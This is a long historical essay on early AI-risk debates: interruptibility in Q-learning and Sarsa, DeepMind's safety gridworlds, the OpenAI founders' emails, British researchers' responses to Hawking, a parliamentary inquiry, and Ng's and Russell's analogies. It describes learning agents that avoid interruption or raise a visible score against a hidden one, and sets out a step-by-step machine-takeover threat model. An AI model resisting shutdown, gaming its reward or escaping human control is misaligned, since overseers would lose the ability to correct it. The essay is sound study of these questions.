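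Whether interruptions affect what the robot learns depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate *Q* of the future reward from each action in each situation. After an action, it moves the estimate towards *r* + *γ* max *Q*, where *r* is the reward just received, *γ* is a discount on later rewards, and max *Q* is the estimated value of the best action available next. The rule uses that best action even if a person forces the robot to do something else, so the interruption does not make going outside look worse. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so it does learn from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to correct this, but their proofs cover only particular learning methods under stated conditions and do not provide a switch that works on any machine.

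In late 2017 DeepMind released a set of simple two-dimensional games for testing safety. According to Fortune (2017), the aims included switching off a dangerous AI and preventing unintended side effects. In several of the games, the program receives one score while the researchers keep a second, hidden score that measures what they actually want. DeepMind tried two good learning programs on these games, and both did poorly, raising the visible score at the expense of the hidden one.

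The companies could also use this research to reassure people. In a June 2016 commentary for Fortune, Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun wrote that doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration" but that the right course was to get to work, and they gave as an example Google's research on how people could interrupt an AI system.

### What the emails add

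Musk helped to found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024. Both sides released old emails during the case, including those OpenAI (2024) posted in December. Each side had reasons to choose messages that helped it, and some passages are still blacked out. The emails contain very little about what DeepMind's founders told one another, so they are mainly evidence about OpenAI.

The leaders' public and private statements differed most clearly on openness. In December 2015, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* attacked OpenAI's plan with a story about a bomb so cheap that every household could build one, and so delicate that a small mistake would destroy a hemisphere. Someone sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied on 2 January 2016, summarising the worry as a "hard takeoff", meaning a sudden jump in ability, in a world where safe AI is harder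 to build than unsafe AI. He did not dispute that this could happen. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

Three weeks earlier, Sutskever and Brockman had told the public that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. They had not promised to publish everything forever. Brockman wrote in a draft answer to Wired that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, but he did not mention recruitment.

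The emails also show that private timelines could be very different from public ones. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", which is close to what Bengio was saying in public. By July 2017 Sutskever thought that within about four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm after two to four more years of experiments.

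| Date | Who was speaking, and to whom | How far off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg, to LessWrong | Human-level AI: 50 percent chance by 2028 | TIME |
| February 2015 | Hassabis, to the press | Anything to worry about: "many, many decades" | TweakTown |
| Early 2015 | Altman, on his blog | Hard to say whether ten years or a hundred | *Machine intelligence, part 1* |
| December 2015 | Brockman and Sutskever, to the public | Hard to predict | OpenAI |
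| July 2017 | Sutskever, privately to Musk and Brockman | AGI possible in about six to eight years | OpenAI |
| January 2018 | Brockman, privately to Musk and colleagues | AGI "can really happen" within ten years | OpenAI |

The two shortest forecasts come from private emails, but OpenAI needed money when its leaders wrote them. Sutskever's email asked for a much larger computer cluster, and Brockman's was about persuading donors and investors. Sutskever also made two short-term predictions in the same email that proved wrong. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and OpenAI to solve the problem of images designed to fool neural networks by the end of August. Legg's forecast is better evidence that "many, many decades" did not fully represent what DeepMind's founders believed, because he published it before the company had much to sell.

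### Sincere worry or reassurance?

There is good evidence that the leaders chose their words to suit their audience. While drafting OpenAI's announcement, Musk wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Brockman wanted the messaging to appeal to researchers, many of whom disliked talk of doomsday. In June 2015 Altman suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new lab was under way. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and listed doing more safety work as one way to keep it.

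The same email is also good evidence of sincere worry. Brockman wanted OpenAI's safety work to be more than the "fig leaf" Musk had seen at other institutions, and wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In November 2015 Altman planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman criticised AI experts who did not think safety was an issue, and suggested that these experts did not really believe they would ever build AGI.

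The leaders sounded more worried in their private emails than in their announcements, which suggests that their public concern wasn't only for show. People who wanted Musk's support had a reason to agree with him, since he cared about the risk and controlled much of the money. But this can't explain Altman's blog posts, which came out before he proposed OpenAI to Musk, or Legg's interview in 2011. Most of these leaders probably believed in the danger but said less about how bad it could be and how soon it might come because of recruitment and business. Suleyman is the main exception, since his public statements give little sign that he shared Legg's fear.

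The emails most undermine the idea that responsible builders would handle the problem, because the builders did not trust one another. Altman wanted to build AGI before Google did. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, but that his own terms would let him become a dictator too. OpenAI's founders refused his demands for control, according to OpenAI's counterclaims against him (OpenAI, 2025). Brockman promised in January 2018 that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he proposed a massive data centre, custom chips and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017.

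## British researchers divided over Hawking's warning

Soon after Stephen Hawking gave his warning to the BBC, reporters asked British AI and robotics researchers whether he was right. Some took the possibility of superhuman machines seriously but sounded calmer than Hawking. Others thought the danger came from machines that were too stupid, or wanted to discuss who would be responsible for AI's mistakes. They disagreed less about what to do, and in 2016 people on both sides asked Parliament for similar things.

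Four days after the interview, Ingham and Mollard (2014) reported the first reactions for the news agency AFP in *Artificial intelligence*. Tony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, said that full AI was probably many decades away and would certainly not arrive in his lifetime. He said robots still did badly in noisy places full of moving objects because they lacked common sense. Allan Tucker of Brunel University thought the biggest obstacle was motivation. Evolution had given people a drive to survive, and he expected it to be very hard to build one into a machine. Omohundro and Russell had argued that nobody would need to build one in, since a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running.

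### Shanahan, Davison and Boden

Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, was writing *The Technological Singularity*, published in 2015. According to the publisher's description, quoted on Slate Star Codex, human-level AI is possible in theory but difficult to build, and superintelligence could follow it very rapidly. The publisher calls this both "an existential threat to humanity" and an opportunity on the same scale. Shanahan also advised CSER, the Cambridge risk centre, and signed the open letter of January 2015. Yet Ingram, who reported Shanahan's reply to Hawking for Imperial, described him as one of many academics with a "less pessimistic outlook". The two descriptions are compatible, because someone can think superintelligence could arrive rapidly and still expect it to go well.

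Andrew Davison, also at Imperial, sounded more worried. Davison, who had invented MonoSLAM, a method that lets a moving camera map its surroundings and work out its own position, wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity "very seriously" since 2006, and that superhuman AI might arrive within 20 or 30 years. Ray Kurzweil's book on the subject had impressed him, as had progress in his own field, where better statistical methods and cheap processors were giving computers some human-like and even superhuman visual abilities. He said he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp", though he did not predict disaster. He also joked that he was going out on a limb in "proper scientific circles", suggesting he expected colleagues to disapprove.

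Researchers could sign the open letter and support research on safety without believing that human-level AI was close. According to CSER, Margaret Boden, professor of cognitive science at Sussex, was one of its advisers and signed along with Shanahan. But in June 2015 she gave a lecture at the centre called "Human-level AI: Is it Looming or Illusory?", in which she described what AI could do as "specialised tricks".

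### The danger of stupid machines

Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, thought Hawking was both wrong and right. He had heard the prediction before from his former boss at Reading, the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick. In 1997 Warwick had forecast that robots with the brain power of insects would lead to robots as clever as cats, and then to machines that would subjugate people. In his New Scientist article *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop gave three reasons why computers would never reproduce the whole human mind.

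The first was the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers may be perfect, but the person understands none of them, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. The second was Bishop's own argument, "Dancing with Pixies". He argued that if running a program could make a robot conscious, a cup of tea would be conscious too, because the changing states of almost any object can be matched to the steps of a program. Bishop thought this absurd and concluded that no program is conscious. The third came from the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that mathematicians can see the truth of some statements in a way that no computation can reproduce.

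Bishop's first two arguments do not address the danger Russell described, which does not require consciousness. A program that gives perfect answers without understanding them is just as capable as one that understands. Penrose's argument would limit what machines can do, but a machine could be dangerous without matching mathematicians at everything. Bishop also conceded that if a program could reproduce every aspect of the human mind, accelerating progress would "of course" eventually run away. His disagreement with Hawking therefore depends almost entirely on the philosophy of mind.

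Bishop agreed with Hawking that AI was a threat, but his reason was autonomous weapons. He thought that if opposing sides had poorly designed systems that could open fire without human approval, the systems might react to each other and turn a small incident into a catastrophe. Neither system would have to be clever, as long as both reacted faster than an officer could intervene. Bishop belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had been co-founded by Noel Sharkey, a Sheffield roboticist who had campaigned for years against weapons that choose their own targets. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons* reported Bishop's view the week after Hawking's interview.

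Alan Bundy of Edinburgh also blamed stupid machines, but thought the threat was much smaller. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016), he argued that worry about very clever machines distracts from the danger of machines that are "too dumb", which threaten individual people but not humanity. Bishop's weapons are a reasonable counterexample, since a stupid machine can do as much damage as the weapons it controls. Tony Prescott, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Sheffield who later gave evidence to Parliament, also rejected Hawking's warning in *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind* (2015).

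### Winfield and the chances of a takeover

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, was one of the most dismissive. In a British Academy debate in 2017, he called the threat of an out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy", though perhaps an interesting one to discuss in the pub. Robohub printed his opening statement in *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017). He said robots should be safe for the same reasons that washing machines and aeroplanes should be, and that they needed old-fashioned, "rather dull" safety engineering. He was more concerned about the "rather unintelligent" programs already deciding on people's loans, and about who would share in the wealth AI created.

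Winfield did not put a number on the threat. One way to defend his confidence is to list everything that must happen before a machine takes over:

- People build human-level AI.
- It redesigns itself into a superintelligence.
- Its objective conflicts with what people need.
- It gets enough resources to pursue that objective.
- People fail to stop it.

If each of these five steps has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 1 in 3,000. A takeover can therefore be unlikely even if no single step is far-fetched.

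But the steps are probably not independent. Suppose that either intelligence grows reliably with computing power, and each step has a 90 percent chance, or it does not, and each has a 10 percent chance. If these two possibilities are equally likely, each step still has a 50 percent chance on its own. But the chance of all five is ½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵, or about 30 percent, nearly ten times the first answer.

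Dependence between the steps can also make a takeover less likely. Rodney Brooks expected people to deal with many badly behaved machines before they met a murderous one. If that experience cut the chance of the last step from 50 to 10 percent, and the other four steps stayed independent at 50 percent each, the chance of a takeover would fall to about 0.6 percent.

The multiplication works without independence if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. By the last step, the machine would already be superintelligent and have plenty of resources. Switching it off sounds simple to someone who forgets this and pictures a present-day robot. The list also covers only one route to disaster. Bishop's weapons could cause a catastrophe without the first two steps.

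A small probability may still matter if the harm is extreme. There were more than seven billion people in 2014, so a 3 percent chance of killing everyone amounts, on average, to more than 200 million deaths, and even a 1 in 3,000 chance amounts to about two million. A sceptic can fairly reply that this reasoning makes any invented disaster look urgent if it is big enough, so it matters whether there is good evidence for each step. If the steps are close to independent, these probabilities support the view that a takeover is unlikely, but calling it a fantasy would require a much smaller probability than anyone had good grounds for.

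### Regulation and responsibility

Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath disliked the idea that AI would "take over", because she did not see it as separate from people. "AI just makes us smarter: it's wrong to think of it as alien," she told The Observer (2015). She compared AI to other dangers that people had created as they got smarter, including climate change and nuclear weapons. For her, the question was whether people could keep regulating themselves well enough to avoid serious damage. She thought they were "doing pretty well" so far, and that engineers knew many ways to make systems safe but could not guarantee against mistakes. In Bryson's view, AI risk is a political problem as well as a technical one, and her comparison with nuclear weapons shows that it could still include a very large disaster.

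Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning, also wanted to avoid the usual depictions of AI. In a 2015 Guardian article, *How to Prevent Creeping Artificial Intelligence Becoming Creepy*, he contrasted the obedient, emotionally intelligent computers of Star Trek and Iron Man with the dystopia that Musk described. He focused instead on "creeping" AI, which spreads gradually.

Bryson, Boden and Winfield had already worked together on rules for robots. In 2010 two British research councils held a workshop whose participants drafted five "Principles of Robotics" for people who design, build and use them. Winfield, in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, summarises them:

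- Robots are tools, and nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security".
- Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and robots should comply with existing law as far as is practicable.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
- Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, and it should be obvious that they are machines.
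- It should be clear who is legally responsible for each robot.

The second principle states who should take the blame but not who will be in control, since a company can be legally responsible for a machine it cannot stop. The exception in the first principle also allows the weapons that most worried Bishop and Sharkey.

### The House of Commons inquiry

MPs on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. They received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened the first hearing, on 24 May, by quoting Musk's remark about summoning the demon. Later Graham Stringer apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", whether AI and robotics might get out of control as they do in the film (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016).

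The first four witnesses came close to dismissing Hawking's warning. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that "we are an awfully long way away" and that science fiction could distract people from jobs and growth. Stephen Muggleton, representing AAAI, agreed. Nick Jennings, from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, said that nobody in the room would be troubled by it in their lifetime. When Stringer remarked that the witnesses were not ruling it out, Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, replied that if people used and regulated the technology properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

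This was more confident than the panel's earlier answers justified. Another MP, Jim Dowd, had asked how anyone could be sure that a learning system was learning what its makers intended. Jennings said that engineers could now prove important facts about software that stays the same, but that nobody really knew how to do this in general for software that adapts. Without such a method, regulators would find it hard to tell which systems were safe.

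Winfield explained the difficulty in his written evidence. Engineers who verify a program assume that its behaviour will never change, but a learning system's behaviour does change, so the original check no longer applies. He wrote that it was also impossible to look inside a trained neural network and find out why it had made a particular decision. For these reasons, existing safety-critical software did not use AI. Winfield thought researchers might solve the first problem, but the second might have no solution, although engineers could avoid it by choosing other kinds of AI. He called many public fears "undoubtedly misplaced", yet his evidence is a good reason to doubt that ordinary safety engineering would be enough for powerful learning systems.

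Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, spoke on the next panel. He told the MPs that in several surveys the average expert saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of it arriving in the 2020s. He said it would be too early to study the safety of most technologies this far in advance, but that AI might change society so much that it was worth an exception. He wanted MPs to make rules that would still work if AI became far more capable. According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, he warned governments not to assume a clear upper limit on what AI could do.

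Cotton-Barratt and Winfield both wanted people to be able to understand a machine's decisions, but for different reasons. Winfield wanted investigators to be able to find out what caused a disaster, as they do with air accidents. Cotton-Barratt wanted people to know whether a powerful system was safe before they gave it any autonomy. Investigating accidents has made flying very safe, but it only works if people are still alive afterwards to learn from them.

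The witnesses also nearly agreed about institutions. Jennings praised Mary Warnock's commission, which examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, and contrasted it with Britain's failure to consult the public early enough about genetically modified crops. The Oxford and Cambridge risk centres, in joint evidence with two other groups, asked for a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI. Winfield suggested that a Royal Commission might work out what regulation was needed.

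The MPs took up this idea. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute. The MPs thought it was too soon for sector-wide regulation. The introduction uses Boden's phrase about specialised tricks, then quotes a warning by "Professor Stephen Hawking and others", including Stuart Russell, that dismissing highly intelligent machines could be "our worst mistake ever". The conclusions list verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the main ethical issues, and do not mention superintelligence or extinction. The MPs had found plenty of work that both sides supported, and could recommend it without deciding whether Hawking was right.

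The inquiry also heard evidence on autonomous weapons but made no recommendation about them. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons causing unnecessary harm, said that a human should always specify the target. The government held that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

Discussion in Parliament continued after the inquiry. On 19 July 2017, Bostrom and Bryson both spoke about how to make AI safe for humans at a meeting chaired by the astronomer Martin Rees, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. The APPG is an informal group of members from both Houses.

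### How British was the division?

Researchers outside Britain made similar arguments. Ingham and Mollard also spoke to Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, who called Hawking's warning "over the top" and said he had no data to support it. Cohn's doubts about common sense were close to those of LeCun and Brooks.

Britain was more unusual in having academic centres that studied extreme risks. The philosopher Huw Price had founded CSER at Cambridge with Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Price told the MPs in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that he was also directing a new centre on the future of intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley. Cotton-Barratt said he knew of no other academic centres working on these questions, though he had an interest in saying so, and Russell began his own centre at Berkeley the same year. Still, British MPs could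 hear from a university researcher who studied the long-term risk full time, and British sceptics met such people at lectures and on panels. This may partly explain why Boden advised a centre for existential risk while doubting that human-level AI was near.

Robotics ethics was also strong in Britain, though less distinctive. In April 2016 the British Standards Institute published BS 8611, a guide to designing robots ethically. Winfield had helped draft it and believed it was the world's first standard of its kind. Designers can use it to assess hazards such as deception, addiction and loss of privacy. But Winfield credited a European project, the EURON Roboethics Roadmap of 2006, with the first European work on the subject. By 2016 he was also helping lead an international effort by the IEEE, the engineers' association.

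## When to start work: overpopulation on Mars against Rutherford's moonshine

Andrew Ng used an analogy about Mars, and Stuart Russell used one about atomic energy, to explain when researchers should start working on AI risk. They disagreed about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, which is what people usually remember, and about whether anyone could do useful work so early.

### Ng's comparison

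In late February 2015 Ng told the website Fusion, in an interview now on Splinter, that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". In a few hundred years, he said, people on Mars might be dying of pollution, and somebody might ask how he could not care about them. His answer was that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI was also so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively.

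Ng repeated the comparison for two years, with small changes. In March 2016 he said he had no objection to other people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). On Quora he wrote, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" By March 2017 he was telling a Stanford audience that the worry was only "a little bit like" one about Mars, as Lynch reported. Later that year *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quoted a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out".

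That ending changes the argument. In 2015 Ng said that he could do nothing useful yet, which doesn't imply that there will be enough time later. His original argument was roughly this:

1. AI that could threaten humanity is probably hundreds of years away.
2. Nobody can do useful work on its safety until it is much closer.
3. Other problems, such as job losses, are close enough to work on.
4. Researchers should therefore work on those problems and leave evil AI alone for now.

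Ng undermined the first premise himself. In his Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote that his group was hoping for a breakthrough but that nobody there could say when it would come. If so, nobody could be sure it was centuries away. He also wrote that fear of killer AI was already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". This is hard to reconcile with the budgets of the two main institutes studying the risk, which were about $1 million a year each.

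The second premise is more important, because even a distant problem may be worth working on if somebody knows how. Members of the forum LessWrong discussed this in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One agreed with Ng that no productive approach existed, but noted that he hadn't considered whether the problem was worth working on unproductively. Another complained that Ng had compared AI risk to a problem that would be absurd to work on, because several other things have to happen first. Both points seem fair. When nobody knows how to approach a problem, somebody has to find out, and that work looks unproductive until it succeeds. The Future of Life Institute had also published a long list of possible research problems about six weeks before Ng's interview.

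### Russell's reply

Russell had told his story three months before Ng's interview, in reply to Rodney Brooks's guess that malevolent AI was centuries away. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, probably the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

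Szilard's idea depended on the neutron. An atomic nucleus repels a proton, because both are positively charged, but it does not repel a neutron, which has no charge. If one neutron could break a nucleus and release two neutrons, those could break two more nuclei, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be enough neutrons to break every nucleus in about half a kilogram of uranium.

In their 2016 reply to Oren Etzioni, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe drew the moral that it is better "to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it". As an argument, the story runs like this:

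1. The leading expert on atoms said that atomic power was hopeless.
2. Another scientist had the key idea a day later.
3. AI experts cannot rule out a similar surprise in their own field.
4. Their doubts are therefore a poor reason to wait.

This challenges Ng's dates but does not address whether early work is useful. Russell (2017) addressed that question in conference slides with one-line answers to common reasons for ignoring the risk. He answered the claim that it was too soon to worry by imagining an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2066 and asking "when exactly do we worry?" He replied to Ng that it was as if people were "spending billions moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe".

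In a 2019 article for IEEE Spectrum, Stuart Russell argued that the right time to start work depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If an asteroid were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. He also compared AI development to moving people to Mars with no plan for air, food or drink.

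| Comparison | How far off | Warning before the harm | Use of early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's Mars | Centuries | Generations, as the colony fills up | None |
| Rutherford and Szilard | Unknown, and experts may be wrong | Perhaps very little | Not addressed |
| Russell's asteroid | About 50 years, on a known date | Decades | Essential |
| Russell's Mars | The move has already begun | None after landing | Essential |

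Russell's Mars analogy is more accurate than Ng's in one respect, because companies were spending billions on making AI more capable, while nobody was moving billions of people to Mars. Russell also changed the harm from overcrowding, which happens slowly and visibly, to a lack of air, which kills settlers as soon as they arrive. Ng's analogy fits AI if people will live with very capable machines for a long time before anything goes badly wrong, while Russell's fits if the first such machine could be fatal.

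But Russell's comparisons make early work look easier than it was. Astronomers would know where the asteroid was, and everyone knows that people need air. Ng complained that nobody knew the equivalent for AI. Russell thought the equivalent was that machines should not pursue a fixed objective that might be wrong. His comparison with air holds only if he was right about that.

### What Rutherford meant

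*MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), a short item in New Zealand's Evening Star, confirms the date of the speech. It carries a cable from London, dated 11 September, reporting that Rutherford said experiments had proved hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine.

The Times printed a longer report, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes. In it, Rutherford discussed firing protons at atoms with the new accelerator built by John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few hit that the process used more energy than it produced. Rutherford correctly called this method "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". If The Times reported him accurately, his mistake was to also dismiss every other way of getting power from the transformation of atoms.

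Rutherford had a good reason to be impatient. According to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, when his laboratory split the atom in 1932, a popular newspaper told its readers that the electrical power available to mankind might be multiplied by 160. Many AI researchers were also answering exaggerated press reports in 2014. But a scientist who is right to reject such reports can still be wrong about what will happen.

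Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction also quotes, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release the energy in atoms, and that his public denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible new weapon. A hidden motive is hard to establish when the remarks look like ordinary scepticism, and one of the blog's readers doubted that an ambitious scientist would behave this way. If Jenkin is right, though, Rutherford is an example of an expert whose public reassurances were a poor guide to what he believed, rather than one who failed to see what was coming.

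Russell took the date of Szilard's idea, within a day of Rutherford's remark, from the historian Richard Rhodes. Another of the blog's readers, citing Rhodes, pointed out that the remark had bothered Szilard. The two events were therefore probably connected, so the short gap between them is weak evidence of how quickly expert denials usually fail.

Szilard also had only an idea in 1933, because he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons could split uranium in January 1939, and Szilard demonstrated the reaction for himself that March. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor on 2 December 1942, more than nine years after Rutherford's speech, and the first atomic bombs followed in 1945. Even in Russell's example, almost twelve years passed between the idea and the weapon.

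### Whether Szilard's early start helped

Those twelve years are a reasonable test of early work, because Szilard foresaw the danger and tried to do something about it. MIRI published a study of his efforts by Katja Grace, who also worked on AI forecasts, and summarised her conclusions in *New report* (2015).

Szilard's predictions were very good. He expected a chain reaction to be possible, to produce bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and to matter in a war with Germany. His actions were less successful. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction. It is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. He did persuade other physicists to withhold sensitive results, but this secrecy largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, declined to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. Several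 governments then began weapons programmes. Szilard probably slowed the German programme somewhat, but it fell far behind the American one for other reasons. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt, but the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

This history supports Ng more than Russell. The dispute over Joliot-Curie's paper and the letter to Roosevelt both came after physicists had discovered fission. Szilard had started work more than five years before that discovery, but apparently little he tried in that time worked. Those years may still have helped him recognise at once what fission meant.

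### Ninety-five predictions

Rutherford's mistake is famous because he was wrong so soon. Many confident forecasts of technologies that did not arrive, several of them about AI, could be used to support the opposite moral. Alan Turing expected a computer to do well in his conversation test by 2000. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, thought that a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines that forecast and four others. An estimate of how often experts are wrong would also have to include forecasts that have been forgotten.

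*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) had used such a list, with 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and collected by MIRI's researchers. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the middle of any range. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common. About a third of the predictions labelled as expert fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

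They had a good explanation for the disagreement. Experts do well when they make similar judgements repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but nobody had ever seen human-level AI arrive. They also distinguished "grind", meaning progress through steady work and money, from insight. People can estimate how long grind will take, but insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem.

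Brooks had relied on this study in his Robohub essay when he wrote that people just guess. Its most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Several people, including Brooks, had predictions in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

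| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their forecasts seem to differ. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, either because they knew more or because optimists are more likely to choose that work. Brooks's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. As AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out, many individual forecasts must be wrong if they differ by a century, although the forecasts as a whole may still be informative.

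This uncertainty doesn't favour waiting. If nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, nobody can be confident that it is centuries away.

### How the two questions fit together

Starting work early can reduce the risk of being unprepared even if dangerous AI is probably decades away. Suppose, for illustration, that it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 100 years, so the average arrival date is 50 years away, and that preparing for it takes 20 years. Researchers who start now have a 20 percent chance of being unready, because it might arrive in the first 20 years. If they start in 30 years, they won't be ready for 50 years, and the chance rises to 50 percent. Each year of delay adds one percentage point.

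Delay is less risky if the timescale is longer. If arrival is equally likely in any of the next 1,000 years, which is closer to Ng's guess, the two chances fall to 2 percent and 5 percent.

Suppose again that the technology is 100 years away, but that all work is worthless until researchers know what it will look like, which happens 10 years before it arrives. They need 20 years to prepare and have only 10, so they will be unready whenever they start. If they learn the design 30 years ahead instead, they can wait until then and lose nothing. Starting today has no advantage in either case.

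In the intermediate cases, there are still 10 years of warning, and each year of earlier work is worth some fraction of a year of later work. Work in the last 10 years completes half of the job, so earlier work has to complete the rest.

| Value of a year of early work | Chance of being unready: start now | Start in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| A full year | 20% | 50% |
| Half a year | 30% | 60% |
| A quarter of a year | 50% | 80% |
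| Nothing | 100% | 100% |

Starting now cuts the risk by 30 points even if early work is a quarter as useful as later work. The advantage begins to shrink when a year of early work is worth less than a sixth of a later year, and disappears at a ninth. With these numbers, Russell's argument for starting now holds even if much of the early work is wasted, and Ng's argument fails unless that work is almost worthless. They could agree on every date and still disagree about whether to start, because they could differ on how useful early work is.

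### How fast AI arrived

Ng's timescale now looks much too long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (2026), METR reported that the figure had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models. It was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Most of the tasks involve software, and they do not measure whether a machine could or would harm anybody, so they cannot settle Ng's claim that machines turning evil was "hundreds of years" away. But his main reason for thinking it was so distant was the limited ability of existing software, and that reason largely no longer applies.

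Ng was partly right about how the change would happen. He had said that human-level AI would need new algorithms, and his Quora answer named learning from unlabelled data as an exciting possibility, though he did not expect it to matter as soon as it did. Three months after he repeated the Mars comparison at Stanford, Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Those models get most of their initial training from unlabelled text.

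Recent forecasters made similar mistakes. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Professional-level forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. These forecasts are too recent to settle who was right in 2015, but they show that forecasters' past habit of expecting AI too early was no longer a safe guide.

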